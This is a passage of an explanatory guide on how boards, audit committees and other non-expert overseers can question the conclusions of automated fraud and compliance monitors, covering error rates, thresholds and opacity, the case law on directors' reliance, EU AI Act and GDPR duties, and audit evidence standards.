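# How Boards and Other Non-Expert Overseers Can Challenge the Conclusions of AI Monitoring and Auditing

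## What automated monitoring produces and who has to judge it

Automated monitoring uses software to check an organisation's records or activity for anything that looks wrong, such as a payment to a supplier that may not exist, an email that hints at price-fixing, or a login at three in the morning. The software, called a monitor, gives each item a score or a category, and people investigate the items it marks. Companies run monitors over their ledgers and staff messages, audit firms run them over clients' accounts, and public bodies run them over tax returns and benefit claims. AI developers also run them over the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

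The results of automated monitoring go to overseers, who cannot inspect the software. An overseer is a person or body answerable for a system's use or results without having built or run it, such as a board of directors, an audit committee (the directors who watch over a company's accounts and controls) or a senior official. The overseer may receive only a single sentence, such as "the system tested every payment this year and found no material exceptions" (none large enough to matter to the accounts), and has to decide whether to rely on it.

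Directors have long relied on specialists, such as actuaries, whose work they could not redo. But an actuary signs the opinion and can defend it in person. A monitor's conclusion comes from a chain of software and people, and perhaps nobody has followed that chain from end to end. Walker and Fallon Smith, an internal audit professional and the founder of an AI firm, write that when something goes wrong in larger organisations, the IT department blames the data, the data team disowns the problem, and the leadership hands it back to IT.

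### From record to committee paper

Take an invented manufacturer that makes two million supplier payments a year and uses a monitor to look for fictitious suppliers.

An automated monitor can check only the records it is given. If it works from a table of payments, it will miss an expense card payment that isn't in the table, and it can only partly check a row with no bank account number. Audit firms often face this problem. In a survey reported by The Trusted Professional, a publication of the New York State Society of CPAs, 60% of firms named poor client data as an obstacle to modernising their audits, and 53% named lack of access to clients' information and systems. The firms were not a representative sample, so the figures show that the problem is common but not how common it is.

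Next, a model or a set of rules scores each payment on features that somebody has chosen, perhaps the age of the supplier's account, a bank account shared with an employee, or a suspiciously round amount. A fraud that leaves no trace in those features cannot raise the score. The overseer may not even know that a model is involved. PwC's *Your Q1 audit committee guide* (2026) warns that AI may already be part of accounting platforms a company has used for years, and may influence financial reporting even though nobody has labelled it an AI project.

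The model turns the features into a score, say from 0 to 100. Two payments that both score 82 look alike from this point on, even if one got its score because the supplier shares a bank account with a purchasing clerk and the other because it was large and went out on a Sunday.

People also choose the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an item, and they may well base it on how many flags the investigators can handle. If the manufacturer sets it at 80, a payment that scored 79 is left out of every later step. A committee paper can omit the threshold even when everything it says is true.

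Suppose the monitor raises 3,000 flags. Investigators open each one and close it as harmless or pass it on. A closed flag might mean that an investigator phoned the supplier or only glanced at a scanned invoice. Investigators can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, for instance when the screen shows a low risk rating beside the flag. Walker and Fallon Smith suggest that boards ask how many of a system's decisions people review each day and what happens when reviewers run out of capacity. They do not count human oversight as real if management describes it as "continuous monitoring" but can name no specific trigger for a person to step in.

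An analyst then reports in a summary that 2,960 of 3,000 alerts were closed and 40 are under review. The reasons for the closures stay in the case files. The finance director reduces the summary to one line in the committee paper, which is the source of "no material exceptions". Some directors then use AI to summarise the materials they receive. In PwC's 2026 survey, 40% of directors said they use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. Deloitte, which surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies, lists summarising materials among the uses that boards are trying.

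Each step along this path removes mostly doubt and detail, so the final sentence can sound much firmer than the evidence at the start. This can happen without anyone acting improperly.

### The two kinds of error

A monitor can flag a sound item (a false positive) or fail to flag a faulty one (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. When precision is low, investigators spend most of their time investigating honest suppliers. Recall is the share of faulty items that the monitor flags. When recall is low, the monitor misses most of the fraud.

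Lowering the threshold usually catches more fraud but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No setting is correct, so the organisation has to choose which error it would rather accept, and an overseer can understand and question that choice.

Investigators find false positives when they follow up flagged payments, but false negatives remain among the 1,997,000 payments nobody looked at. The manufacturer can therefore use its ordinary follow-up work to estimate precision, provided that the investigators judged correctly, but not recall. The committee paper's statement of "no material exceptions" is a claim about what the monitor missed, and the follow-up files contain evidence only about what it flagged.

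### Every item or a sample

Auditors have traditionally worked by sampling. They select perhaps sixty payments, check the order, invoice and delivery note for each, sometimes write to the supplier, and infer from the sixty what the rest are like. The sample may miss the faulty payments, and probably will if they are rare.

Full-population analysis runs an automated test on every item in a set of records instead of on a sample. This removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but not the risk that the test itself is poor. The test is normally much shallower than a person's check of a sampled item, because it compares fields in a database without calling anyone to confirm them. A fictitious supplier with a complete set of forged paperwork can pass such a test every time. A listener can easily mistake "We tested 100% of transactions" for a claim about accuracy when it only describes coverage.

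A full-population test is good at finding rare faults that show up in the data. Carefully examining a sample is better for finding common faults that the data doesn't show. Auditing standards set their own requirements for what counts as evidence from either method.

### Four kinds of monitor

What an overseer can usefully ask depends on the sort of monitor behind the conclusion.

A rules-based monitor applies conditions that somebody wrote, such as "flag any invoice whose number and amount match an earlier invoice from the same supplier". Anybody can read the rule and dispute it, but a fraudster can also read it and avoid being flagged by changing one digit.

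A statistical monitor measures how far an item is from normal. For example, it might flag a factory's monthly electricity bill that is far above average, given how much the bills normally vary. Overseers should ask which period the analysts treated as normal, because a fraud that has run steadily for five years will look normal against data from those years.

A neural network is a model with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets from examples. One design for accounting data compresses each ledger entry and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. It gives a high score to entries it rebuilds badly, which are unlike most of the others. This can detect odd combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but no line in the program gives the reason for a particular score.

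A language-model monitor uses the technology behind chatbots. A compliance team might instruct it to read staff emails and flag any that suggest an agreement hidden from the auditors. It can give a written reason for each flag, which is convenient but can mislead, because a fluent reason may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Companies already use these newer kinds of monitor. *Oversight in the AI Era*, a PwC memorandum for audit committees by Parker, Berlin and Brown, lists current uses that include machine learning to detect anomalies in system access logs and language processing to flag risky messages in emails and chats. A single product may combine several kinds of monitor, and the overseer then needs to know which kind produced the flags they are shown.

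### Who oversees, and what each can see

The full board usually has primary responsibility for overseeing AI. Parker and colleagues cite PwC's 2024 directors' survey, in which 57% of directors said the full board had primary oversight of emerging technology such as AI and 17% said the audit committee did. They argue that even where the board leads, the audit committee remains responsible for AI in financial reporting, internal controls and compliance, where most of the monitors described above are used.

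| Overseer | What it normally sees | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Management's summaries | Fuller reports, an outside adviser, a change in how management runs the monitor |
| Audit committee | Papers on accounts, controls and compliance; both sets of auditors in person | Thresholds, error rates, a review by internal audit |
| Internal audit | The company's systems, data and case files | Access across the company, and to suppliers' software as far as contracts allow |
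| External auditor | Records that bear on the accounts, and its own tools | Evidence and written representations from management |
| Regulator | Filings, and whatever it obtains in an inspection | Documents and, under some laws, access to the system |

The table shows a trade-off between access and independence. Internal auditors can reach the data and the code, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not regard internal audits of AI as independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External audits are more credible, but if they take place after the system is in use, harm may spread before anyone corrects it. For some high-risk systems, the European Union also uses notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate to check whether a system meets the legal requirements.

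Internal and external auditors both provide assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, based on stated evidence, about whether a claim is true. They also run monitors themselves, so an audit committee may be judging a monitor that belongs to its own external auditor. Parker and colleagues advise the committee to ask the audit partner how the firm tests and validates its AI tools. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which company finance leaders similarly expected auditors to explain better how they reach their findings.

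### Three sources of opacity

An opaque system is one whose route from input to conclusion its overseer cannot follow. There are three quite different reasons why this happens.

One obstacle is that a large neural network is too complex for anyone, including the engineers who trained it, to trace why it gave a payment a score of 82 instead of 60. More disclosure will not help much, but the overseer can have someone test the system from outside, ask for an approximate explanation, or insist on a simpler model.

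When the obstacle is secrecy, someone could follow how the system reached its conclusion, but a vendor guards the details as a trade secret or a department would rather not share them. The remedy is access through a contract clause, a confidentiality agreement or a legal power to demand documents.

Lack of training is the most awkward obstacle to admit. The directors have the documents but don't understand them, although the company's own analysts do. Directors can learn enough to read them, or bring in an expert who answers to the board.

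Training directors in machine learning is wasted effort if the obstacle is a vendor's contract, as is obtaining source code that they cannot read. A reasonable way to tell the cases apart is to ask management who, inside or outside the company, could explain a particular flag. If nobody could, the problem is complexity. If only the vendor could, the problem is likely secrecy, and if the company's data team could, it is likely the directors' lack of training. Often more than one applies.

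Sometimes nobody wrote anything down. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to treat documentation as time-consuming and optional. They also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, explainability is making its workings understandable to humans, and auditability is the capacity for an independent party to evaluate it against set standards. Given adequate records, logs and access, a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, which is encouraging for overseers who will never follow the mathematics.

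### What surveys show about directors' knowledge

The most quoted figure on boards' knowledge of AI comes from Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, a survey of 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025. In it, 66% said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% in the middle of 2024. People often cite the 66% as a share of directors, as Walker and Fallon Smith's article does, but 16% of the respondents were executives. Only 10% said their boards were adding AI specialists as directors.

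Directors seem more confident when asked about their own knowledge. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (March 2026) drew on responses from 274 board members and 351 chief executives. Of the board members, 75% rated their AI knowledge as level with their peers' or ahead of it, though they could still know little if their peers do too. Nearly 40% of the chief executives thought that boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy.

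The best recent evidence on the maturity of AI governance comes from outside auditors. In spring 2026, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, asked audit partners about their largest client. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) reports that 6% described that client's AI governance as advanced, 40% as developed but incomplete or inconsistently applied, and 46% as early-stage. A third named insufficient in-house expertise as a leading problem for AI-related controls, and 26% named poor documentation of models and their decision logic. The Center for Audit Quality's *Three Trends Shaping Business Strategy in 2026* (2026) gives the sample size only as "hundreds of audit partners".

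Insiders are somewhat more positive. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) surveyed 772 directors and executives in the last quarter of 2025. It found that 61% were confident in their organisation's strategy for deploying AI responsibly, although 57% placed their organisation in the first two of five stages of AI maturity. In a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026, carried by Business Wire, 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Some of that 78% may still have been fairly confident, so the two surveys conflict less than they seem to.

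All of these numbers should be discounted somewhat. They reflect opinions, since none of the surveys tested directors, and most come from firms that sell advice on the subject. They also concern AI in general, and monitoring is a small part of what boards have in mind when they discuss AI. When Protiviti asked respondents to pick up to three main benefits they expected from AI, 40% chose more efficient business processes and 9% chose fraud detection and compliance monitoring.

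## What the law asks of overseers and what they are entitled to be told

Directors who know little about AI are still answerable for what their company does with it. They may rely on people who know more, within limits that courts have set over more than a century, mostly in cases about managers, accountants and lawyers. Hardly any of those cases involved software, so applying them to a monitor's conclusion takes some guesswork. Newer European law gives people a right to explanations of automated decisions, but it seldom protects directors.

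### Reliance and oversight in Delaware and the UK

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on outside advisers, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise.

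When the finance director reports that a monitor found "no material exceptions", the audit committee is relying on the finance director, and section 141(e) should protect it. A monitor is not one of the people the section covers, so a committee that reads the result off a dashboard, with nobody vouching for it, would have to argue that the dashboard is one of the company's records. That might work, but it is a weaker position. An easy way to avoid this problem is to have a named officer present the conclusion and answer questions about it.

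Section 141(e) helps directors who received a report, while a line of Delaware cases covers boards that received none or ignored what they got. These cases began with *Caremark* (1996), about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Under its test, which the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed ten years later, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on the company's central risks, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Claimants must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and they usually fail.

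*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, at least at the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, but according to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and warnings that management received never got to the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. In 2021 a lower Delaware court did the same for a claim against Boeing's directors, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case went to trial, so they show what a claimant must allege but not how a court would finally have ruled.

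A good monitor therefore doesn't protect a board that never receives its results. Blue Bell had some monitoring but no route for test results to reach the board. Reporting a monitor's results to the board helps to meet the first half of the *Caremark* test but increases directors' risk under the second, because a serious flag that they saw and did not respond to is evidence against them.

The UK test is less forgiving of carelessness. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge expected of someone in that job. A director who knows more than that is held to a higher standard, so a former head of data science on an audit committee must use what she knows about models. Knowing nothing about models does not lower the standard for her colleagues. UK courts allow directors to delegate tasks, but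 in the litigation over Barings, the bank that collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses, the court held that directors must still supervise the people doing those tasks.

### Centro: what the directors missed

The fullest judicial treatment of reliance is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case. On 6 September 2007 the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, approved accounts that showed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The accounts also omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that Centro had given, after the end of the financial year, for an associated company's short-term debts. A sister group's accounts misclassified another A$500 million. Short-term debt falls due within a year, so investors could not see how much Centro would soon have to repay or refinance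 as credit was becoming harder to get.

The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued the seven directors and the chief financial officer. Management had assured the directors that the accounts complied with accounting standards, and the auditor, PwC, had cleared the accounts. Management's paper on difficult accounting issues did not mention the classification of debt. An experienced auditor testified that non-executive directors (those without a management job) very rarely catch this kind of error. The judge accepted nearly all of this evidence for the directors but still found that all seven had breached their duties.

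He reasoned that Australian law requires the directors themselves to approve the accounts, so they could delegate the drafting and checking but not the reading. They also had the facts they needed, since their board papers regularly covered the group's borrowings and they knew about the guarantees. A note in the accounts explained in plain English that a borrowing counts as current, meaning short-term, unless the company has an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least twelve months. Anyone who read that note and remembered the debts had a reason to ask a question.

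Nobody asked, because every director had relied entirely on the process and the advisers. The judge said, "No director stood back, armed with his own knowledge." He did not accept the volume of paper as an excuse, though one board pack ran to more than 1,180 pages. He said a board can control the information it receives and take more time to read it.

In August, Centro had published preliminary results that showed all of its interest-bearing debt as long-term. Management and PwC found an error in that classification and reclassified about A$1.1 billion as short-term before the final accounts. In its later orders, the Federal Court of Australia (2011) put the amount still misclassified at A$1,514,097,581. Nobody told the directors about the correction, and the judge thought that news of it should have prompted them to investigate.

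The judge required directors to notice an apparent error and ask management about it, but did not expect them to know every accounting standard, check the figures or even be right. The penalties were mild. The six non-executives received neither a fine nor a ban, the chief executive paid A$30,000, and the chief financial officer received a two-year ban.

A New Zealand court had reached the opposite result a year earlier. The directors of Feltex Carpets had also approved accounts that put a bank debt in the wrong category. They had hired Ernst & Young to guide the company through new accounting standards, and the judge called it "utterly unrealistic" to say they should have worked out the standards themselves. The Centro judge did not disagree, but he saw his own case as different because ASIC was asking the directors to use knowledge they already had.

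### What carries over to a machine's conclusion

The Federal Court of Australia said expressly that Centro was not about checking data of a type outside the directors' own knowledge. Most of the data behind a monitor's conclusion is of that type, so Centro is poor authority for the claim that directors must understand the algorithm or redo its work.

It is good authority for the more modest point that directors should question a conclusion that fits badly with what they already know. Take the manufacturer whose monitor found no material exceptions in two million supplier payments. Suppose the audit committee knows that a subsidiary the company bought in March still pays its suppliers from a separate ledger, or that a purchasing manager resigned in June after a whistleblower's complaint. Neither fact proves the conclusion wrong, but each is a reason to question it. A director who knows either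 fact needs no statistics to ask whether the monitor covered that ledger or that manager's suppliers, and one who doesn't ask is in much the same position as the Centro directors.

The Centro directors also had to understand the basic terms in the document they approved. By analogy, a director who approves a paper that depends on a threshold should know what a threshold is. The unreported correction suggests asking management to tell the committee whenever anyone changes the threshold, reruns the test or corrects a result.

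There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. First, approving accounts is a personal duty under statute, while noting a monitoring report usually isn't, so a court would probably tolerate more reliance on the report. The difference is smaller when directors make a formal statement of their own that relies on the monitor. For example, under the UK Corporate Governance Code, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards should declare whether the company's material controls were effective or explain why they have not. A payments monitor could easily be one of those controls.

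The second is that the tests for reasonable reliance assume a human delegate. The Centro judge quoted factors from an earlier case, including how risky the matter is, what enquiries the director made, and whether the director honestly believes the delegate to be trustworthy and competent. That belief can rest on a person's qualifications, reputation and how well they answer questions. For a monitor, the director has little evidence except its record, which is often incomplete because nobody has counted the false negatives.

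### When reliance does protect directors

In March 2026 the same court cleared a board that had relied on its executives. Star Entertainment, a casino operator, had dealt with business partners with reported criminal links. *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, explains that the non-executives were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to escalate serious risks, and that neither did. The board packs contained some of the relevant information, but in appendices or in reports that played it down. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports a penalty of A$700,000 and a six-year disqualification for the chief executive, and a penalty of A$400,000 and a seven-year disqualification for the general counsel.

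The judge criticised the directors he cleared. According to AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*, he noted that they had not actively pressed management on whether it was running Star ethically and lawfully. Capital Brief's *Former Star CEO Matthias Bekier, general counsel Paula Martin breached Corporations Act* reports his warning that an unwieldy board pack is no defence. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, he also said that AI cannot replace directors' genuine engagement with board materials, and that any use of it must be transparent and subject to formal policies. Because many directors now use AI in their oversight role, boards may consult this part of the judgment most.

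Centro and Star differ mainly in that the Centro directors had the facts and didn't use them, while Star's executives failed to pass the facts on to the directors. An overseer who hasn't been told about a monitor's weaknesses is therefore in a fairly safe legal position, which is slightly perverse, since it seems to reward people for not asking. Courts limit this problem by also considering what a director would have discovered with ordinary care. Even so, the directors may escape liability while the company keeps paying the fictitious suppliers, so an overseer who wants to catch fraud should do more than the law requires.

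### Should opaque systems cost directors the courts' deference?

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with reasonable care, even if it turned out badly. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that opaque systems weaken the case for this restraint. They say courts defer because the directors made the decision themselves and were better placed than a judge to make it. Directors who accept the output of a system they neither understand nor question have not really exercised the judgment that courts are supposed to respect.

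In one example, a company's system gradually moves staff away from rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased. Months later, a parliamentary inquiry finds a pattern of exclusion, and the board cannot reconstruct how the system's parameters were set or why nobody checked the effects.

The two authors want to keep the business judgment rule but would make deference depend on whether directors can show real engagement with the system, for instance through records of their deliberations and a procedure for escalating strange outputs. They worry that the EU's AI rules will instead encourage extensive documentation in place of thought.

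The opposing view is that existing company law is adequate. Domenica Lista, the board secretary of the Italian defence company Leonardo, defends it in a post for the ECGI, a corporate governance research network. She argues that the duty to understand what one governs is very old, and that a board that documents how it adopted and supervised an AI system will keep the protection of the business judgment rule. Her post is an opinion piece and gives the Boeing settlement more weight than a settlement justifies, but the Star judgment lends her conclusion some support, because the court easily separated reasonable from unreasonable reliance using the existing tests.

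In practice the two sides recommend much the same behaviour. They differ on whether opacity should count against directors in itself, or only a failure to ask about it. The decided cases fit the second position better. Montagnani and Passador argue partly by analogy with Delaware cases in which boards relied on financial advisers with conflicts of interest, and an opaque system need not have any such conflict. (The people around it may. A vendor wants to keep the contract, and a manager may prefer a threshold that produces few flags.)

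Their argument also applies better to some monitors than to others. When a monitor only reports, the board still decides what to do with the information. But a monitor that blocks payments or freezes accounts without human approval has made the decision itself, which makes it much harder to say whose judgment a court would be deferring to.

US courts have often deferred to the expertise of government agencies, and Justice Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Agencies now report more than 3,600 uses of AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts base deference on whether an agency has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than on the agency's expertise. Each system would have a file recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a big enough change to the model would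 require a new procedure. No court has to follow this proposal, but a senior official could ask for such a file today.

### The EU AI Act: who owes what to whom

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds its own monitor is both. (Some jurisdictions have separate laws on audits of AI developers.)

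| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, with accuracy figures, known risks and what the deployer needs to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, partly through the deployer | Staff who supervise the system in use | A design that lets them understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it |
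| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Workers, other affected people, the provider and authorities | Competent human supervision, logs kept for at least six months, notice to workers before use at work |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision significantly affects | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that controls the data | The person the data describe | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |
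| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | The same person | Protection from fully automated decisions, with exceptions |

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives the board itself any role. The "human oversight" in Article 14 is done by the employee who monitors the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to give that employee the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a board can sensibly ask whether it has done so.

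Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. As The National Law Review reported that July, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed. It therefore probably has little practical force before December 2027.

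### Which monitors count as high-risk

Much audit software may fall outside the high-risk category, because Annex III does not list the monitoring of ledgers or supplier payments. It does list systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work, so software that reads staff emails for signs of misconduct is probably high-risk. It also lists systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are entitled to benefits, which would cover some software that checks benefit claims.

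The entry on credit covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". This exception applies only to the credit entry, though readers can easily mistake it for a general exemption for fraud detection. The entry on workers has no such exception, so it can still cover a tool that looks for fraud in employees' expense claims if the tool also evaluates how those employees behave.

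A provider can also argue that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists the use. The provider might say the system only does preparatory work, or only detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review. Software that compares this year's approvals with last year's might qualify. A provider cannot make this argument for a system that profiles individuals. A provider that does make the argument must document its reasoning, and a board could ask to see that document.

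The high-risk rules therefore probably cover the manufacturer's email monitor but not its supplier monitor. The audit committee might receive a detailed statement of accuracy for the email monitor and nothing for the supplier monitor, even though the supplier monitor matters far more to the accounts.

### What counts as an intelligible explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to AI systems that process personal data, whatever their risk category under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article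 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has read Article 22 broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The same reasoning could apply inside a company. If managers suspend nearly everyone the monitor scores above 80, those suspensions may fall under Article 22 even though managers made them.

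The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what a meaningful explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the information she received showed her to have very good credit.

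An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman needed three things to check her score: the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU held instead that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not follow them. It might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result, such as "with two more years at your present address, you would have passed". The company could not use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it.

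Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally refused access wherever it would reveal a trade secret.

Directors could apply this standard to the board papers they receive, although it doesn't bind the people who write them. Forty pages of technical documentation would fail it, and so would "the model uses advanced analytics", because a reader couldn't learn from either what the system did with the data. But the standard was designed for one person contesting one decision, so even an excellent explanation of why the monitor flagged a particular payment wouldn't show the audit committee how many fictitious suppliers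 the monitor missed.

### How a board gets its information

Almost none of these rights belong to a board. The article that allowed the woman in Vienna to take Dun & Bradstreet to court for an explanation would not have allowed a director of the phone company to do so. The director instead has authority over management, which is usually quicker to use and broader. A board can tell the finance director to produce the monitor's error rates by the next meeting without showing that anybody has suffered harm.

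The company may already have some of the information the committee wants. If the monitor is high-risk, the provider will have to give the company the instructions described in Article 13, including the accuracy figures, and the committee can ask whoever holds them for a copy. If the company has suspended an employee because of a flag, and the GDPR entitles that employee to an explanation, the committee can also ask to read it. If management can't write one, the company has a legal problem, and the committee has reason to doubt that anyone understands the monitor.

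When a vendor runs the system, management can pass on only the information the contract entitles it to. The best time to negotiate this is before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale. Useful terms include the results of accuracy tests, notice of any change to the model, access to logs, and permission for the company to run its own tests. If the monitor belongs to the external auditor, what management can pass on depends on the engagement letter and on what the auditor's regulator expects the audit firm to be able to explain.

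If a vendor still refuses to disclose how its model works, the board and vendor can agree to follow the CJEU's approach to trade secrets. The vendor shows the details to an independent expert bound by confidentiality, who reports to the board on what they mean for the conclusion.

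## Turning a system's conclusion into claims that can be checked

Directors can demand information from management, but they need to know what to ask for. If they ask management to explain the monitor, they will probably get a general presentation. Breaking the conclusion into separate claims and asking about each one is more promising.

Suppose an audit committee reads this in its papers: "The system analysed all 1,000,000 payments, flagged 10,790 and found no material irregularity." The sentence contains at least six claims. Different people are responsible for them, and any one could be false while the others are true.

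| Claim | What a lay member can ask | Document that answers it | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains every payment | "How do you know that no payments are missing?" | A reconciliation of the file to the bank statements and the ledger | "The system processed 100% of the file." |
| The monitor looks for the irregularities that matter | "Can you name a fraud it would not catch?" | The tool's specification, including its known limitations | "It picks up anything unusual." |
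| Someone chose the threshold for good reasons | "Who chose it, and how many more payments would a lower one have flagged?" | A record of the tests behind the threshold and of who approved it | "That's the vendor's default." |
| People cleared the flags properly | "What did they look at before closing a flag?" | The case files | "All alerts were resolved in line with procedure." |
| The other 989,210 payments are sound | "What do we know about the payments it didn't flag?" | A record of any other checks on those payments | "The system found nothing wrong with them." |
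| The system that ran is the one somebody tested | "Which version ran, and what has changed since the last test?" | The version log and the test report for that version | "We always use the latest version." |

Evasive answers are often true. For example, the system may well have processed 100% of the file, but it would have done so even if the file left out half the company's payments. Overseers can test any answer by asking whether management could have given it even if the claim were false.

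Auditors face similar questions about their own software, so their rules are a good source of follow-up questions. These rules bind external auditors, so if the monitor belongs to the company, the committee can use the rules only as a benchmark.

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 2024 it adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic records. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) includes the PCAOB's reasoning. According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose year starts in January, they first apply to the 2026 audit. They set out general principles and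 do not specifically address AI or how audit firms approve their tools. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published guidance on AI in audits that adds no binding requirements but contains more detailed examples.

### The data behind "all"

"All 1,000,000 payments" means every row in a file that somebody extracted from the company's systems. The file might omit a subsidiary, or a week in which the extract failed. It might also lack detail. If the company pays 200 suppliers in one bank transfer, recorded in the file as a single row, the monitor can't check any of those suppliers. The PCAOB amended its standard on evidence to emphasise that the relevance of information depends partly on how detailed it is.

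The best evidence that the file is complete is a reconciliation, which compares the file's total with the total that left the company's bank accounts and explains any difference. A director can read one without technical knowledge. Bank records are useful because the company didn't write them. But the auditor often gets them from the company as an electronic copy, which somebody could have changed before the auditor received it.

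A new paragraph of the evidence standard, AS 1105.10A, deals with this risk. An auditor who uses outside information that the company supplied electronically should first understand where it came from and what the company did to it. The auditor should then either test whether the company changed the information and what effect any changes had, or test the company's controls over receiving and handling it. In an example in the SEC notice, the auditor compares the purchase orders in the company's system with the originals its customers sent. A switch from European to American date formats would be harmless, but a deleted record or an altered amount could make the information unreliable.

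Audit firms objected to the new paragraph through the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which asked in July 2025 for a one-year delay. The CAQ (2025) argued that the paragraph was unclear and could impose significant costs without a matching benefit. It also said the PCAOB had not issued the guidance the SEC had called for a year earlier.

The PCAOB kept the date but relaxed the rule in practice. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the second step after concluding that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that a change has made the information unreliable. The auditor must base that conclusion on the risk of error in the accounts, the importance of the information and the results of other work, including the first step. About two weeks later, the PCAOB (2025) published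 worked examples.

An auditor can therefore follow AS 1105.10A without separately testing the bank data. That seems reasonable when the risk is low, but it is harder to defend when the concern is fraud within the finance department, because the people who handle the file may be the ones committing the fraud. The committee should ask the audit partner whether the team tested the data or judged the risk to be remote, and why.

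PCAOB inspections have found auditors who used technology-assisted analysis without properly evaluating the data the company gave them. In the UK, the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest audit firms approve and maintain their automated tools. All six said that the team on each audit must check that the input data are complete and accurate, but some of the firms' approval documents did not include this requirement.

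### What counts as an irregularity

The word "irregularity" suggests that the monitor would have found any problem, but no monitor can find them all. A monitor that checks for fictitious suppliers will probably miss a bribe paid through a real supplier.

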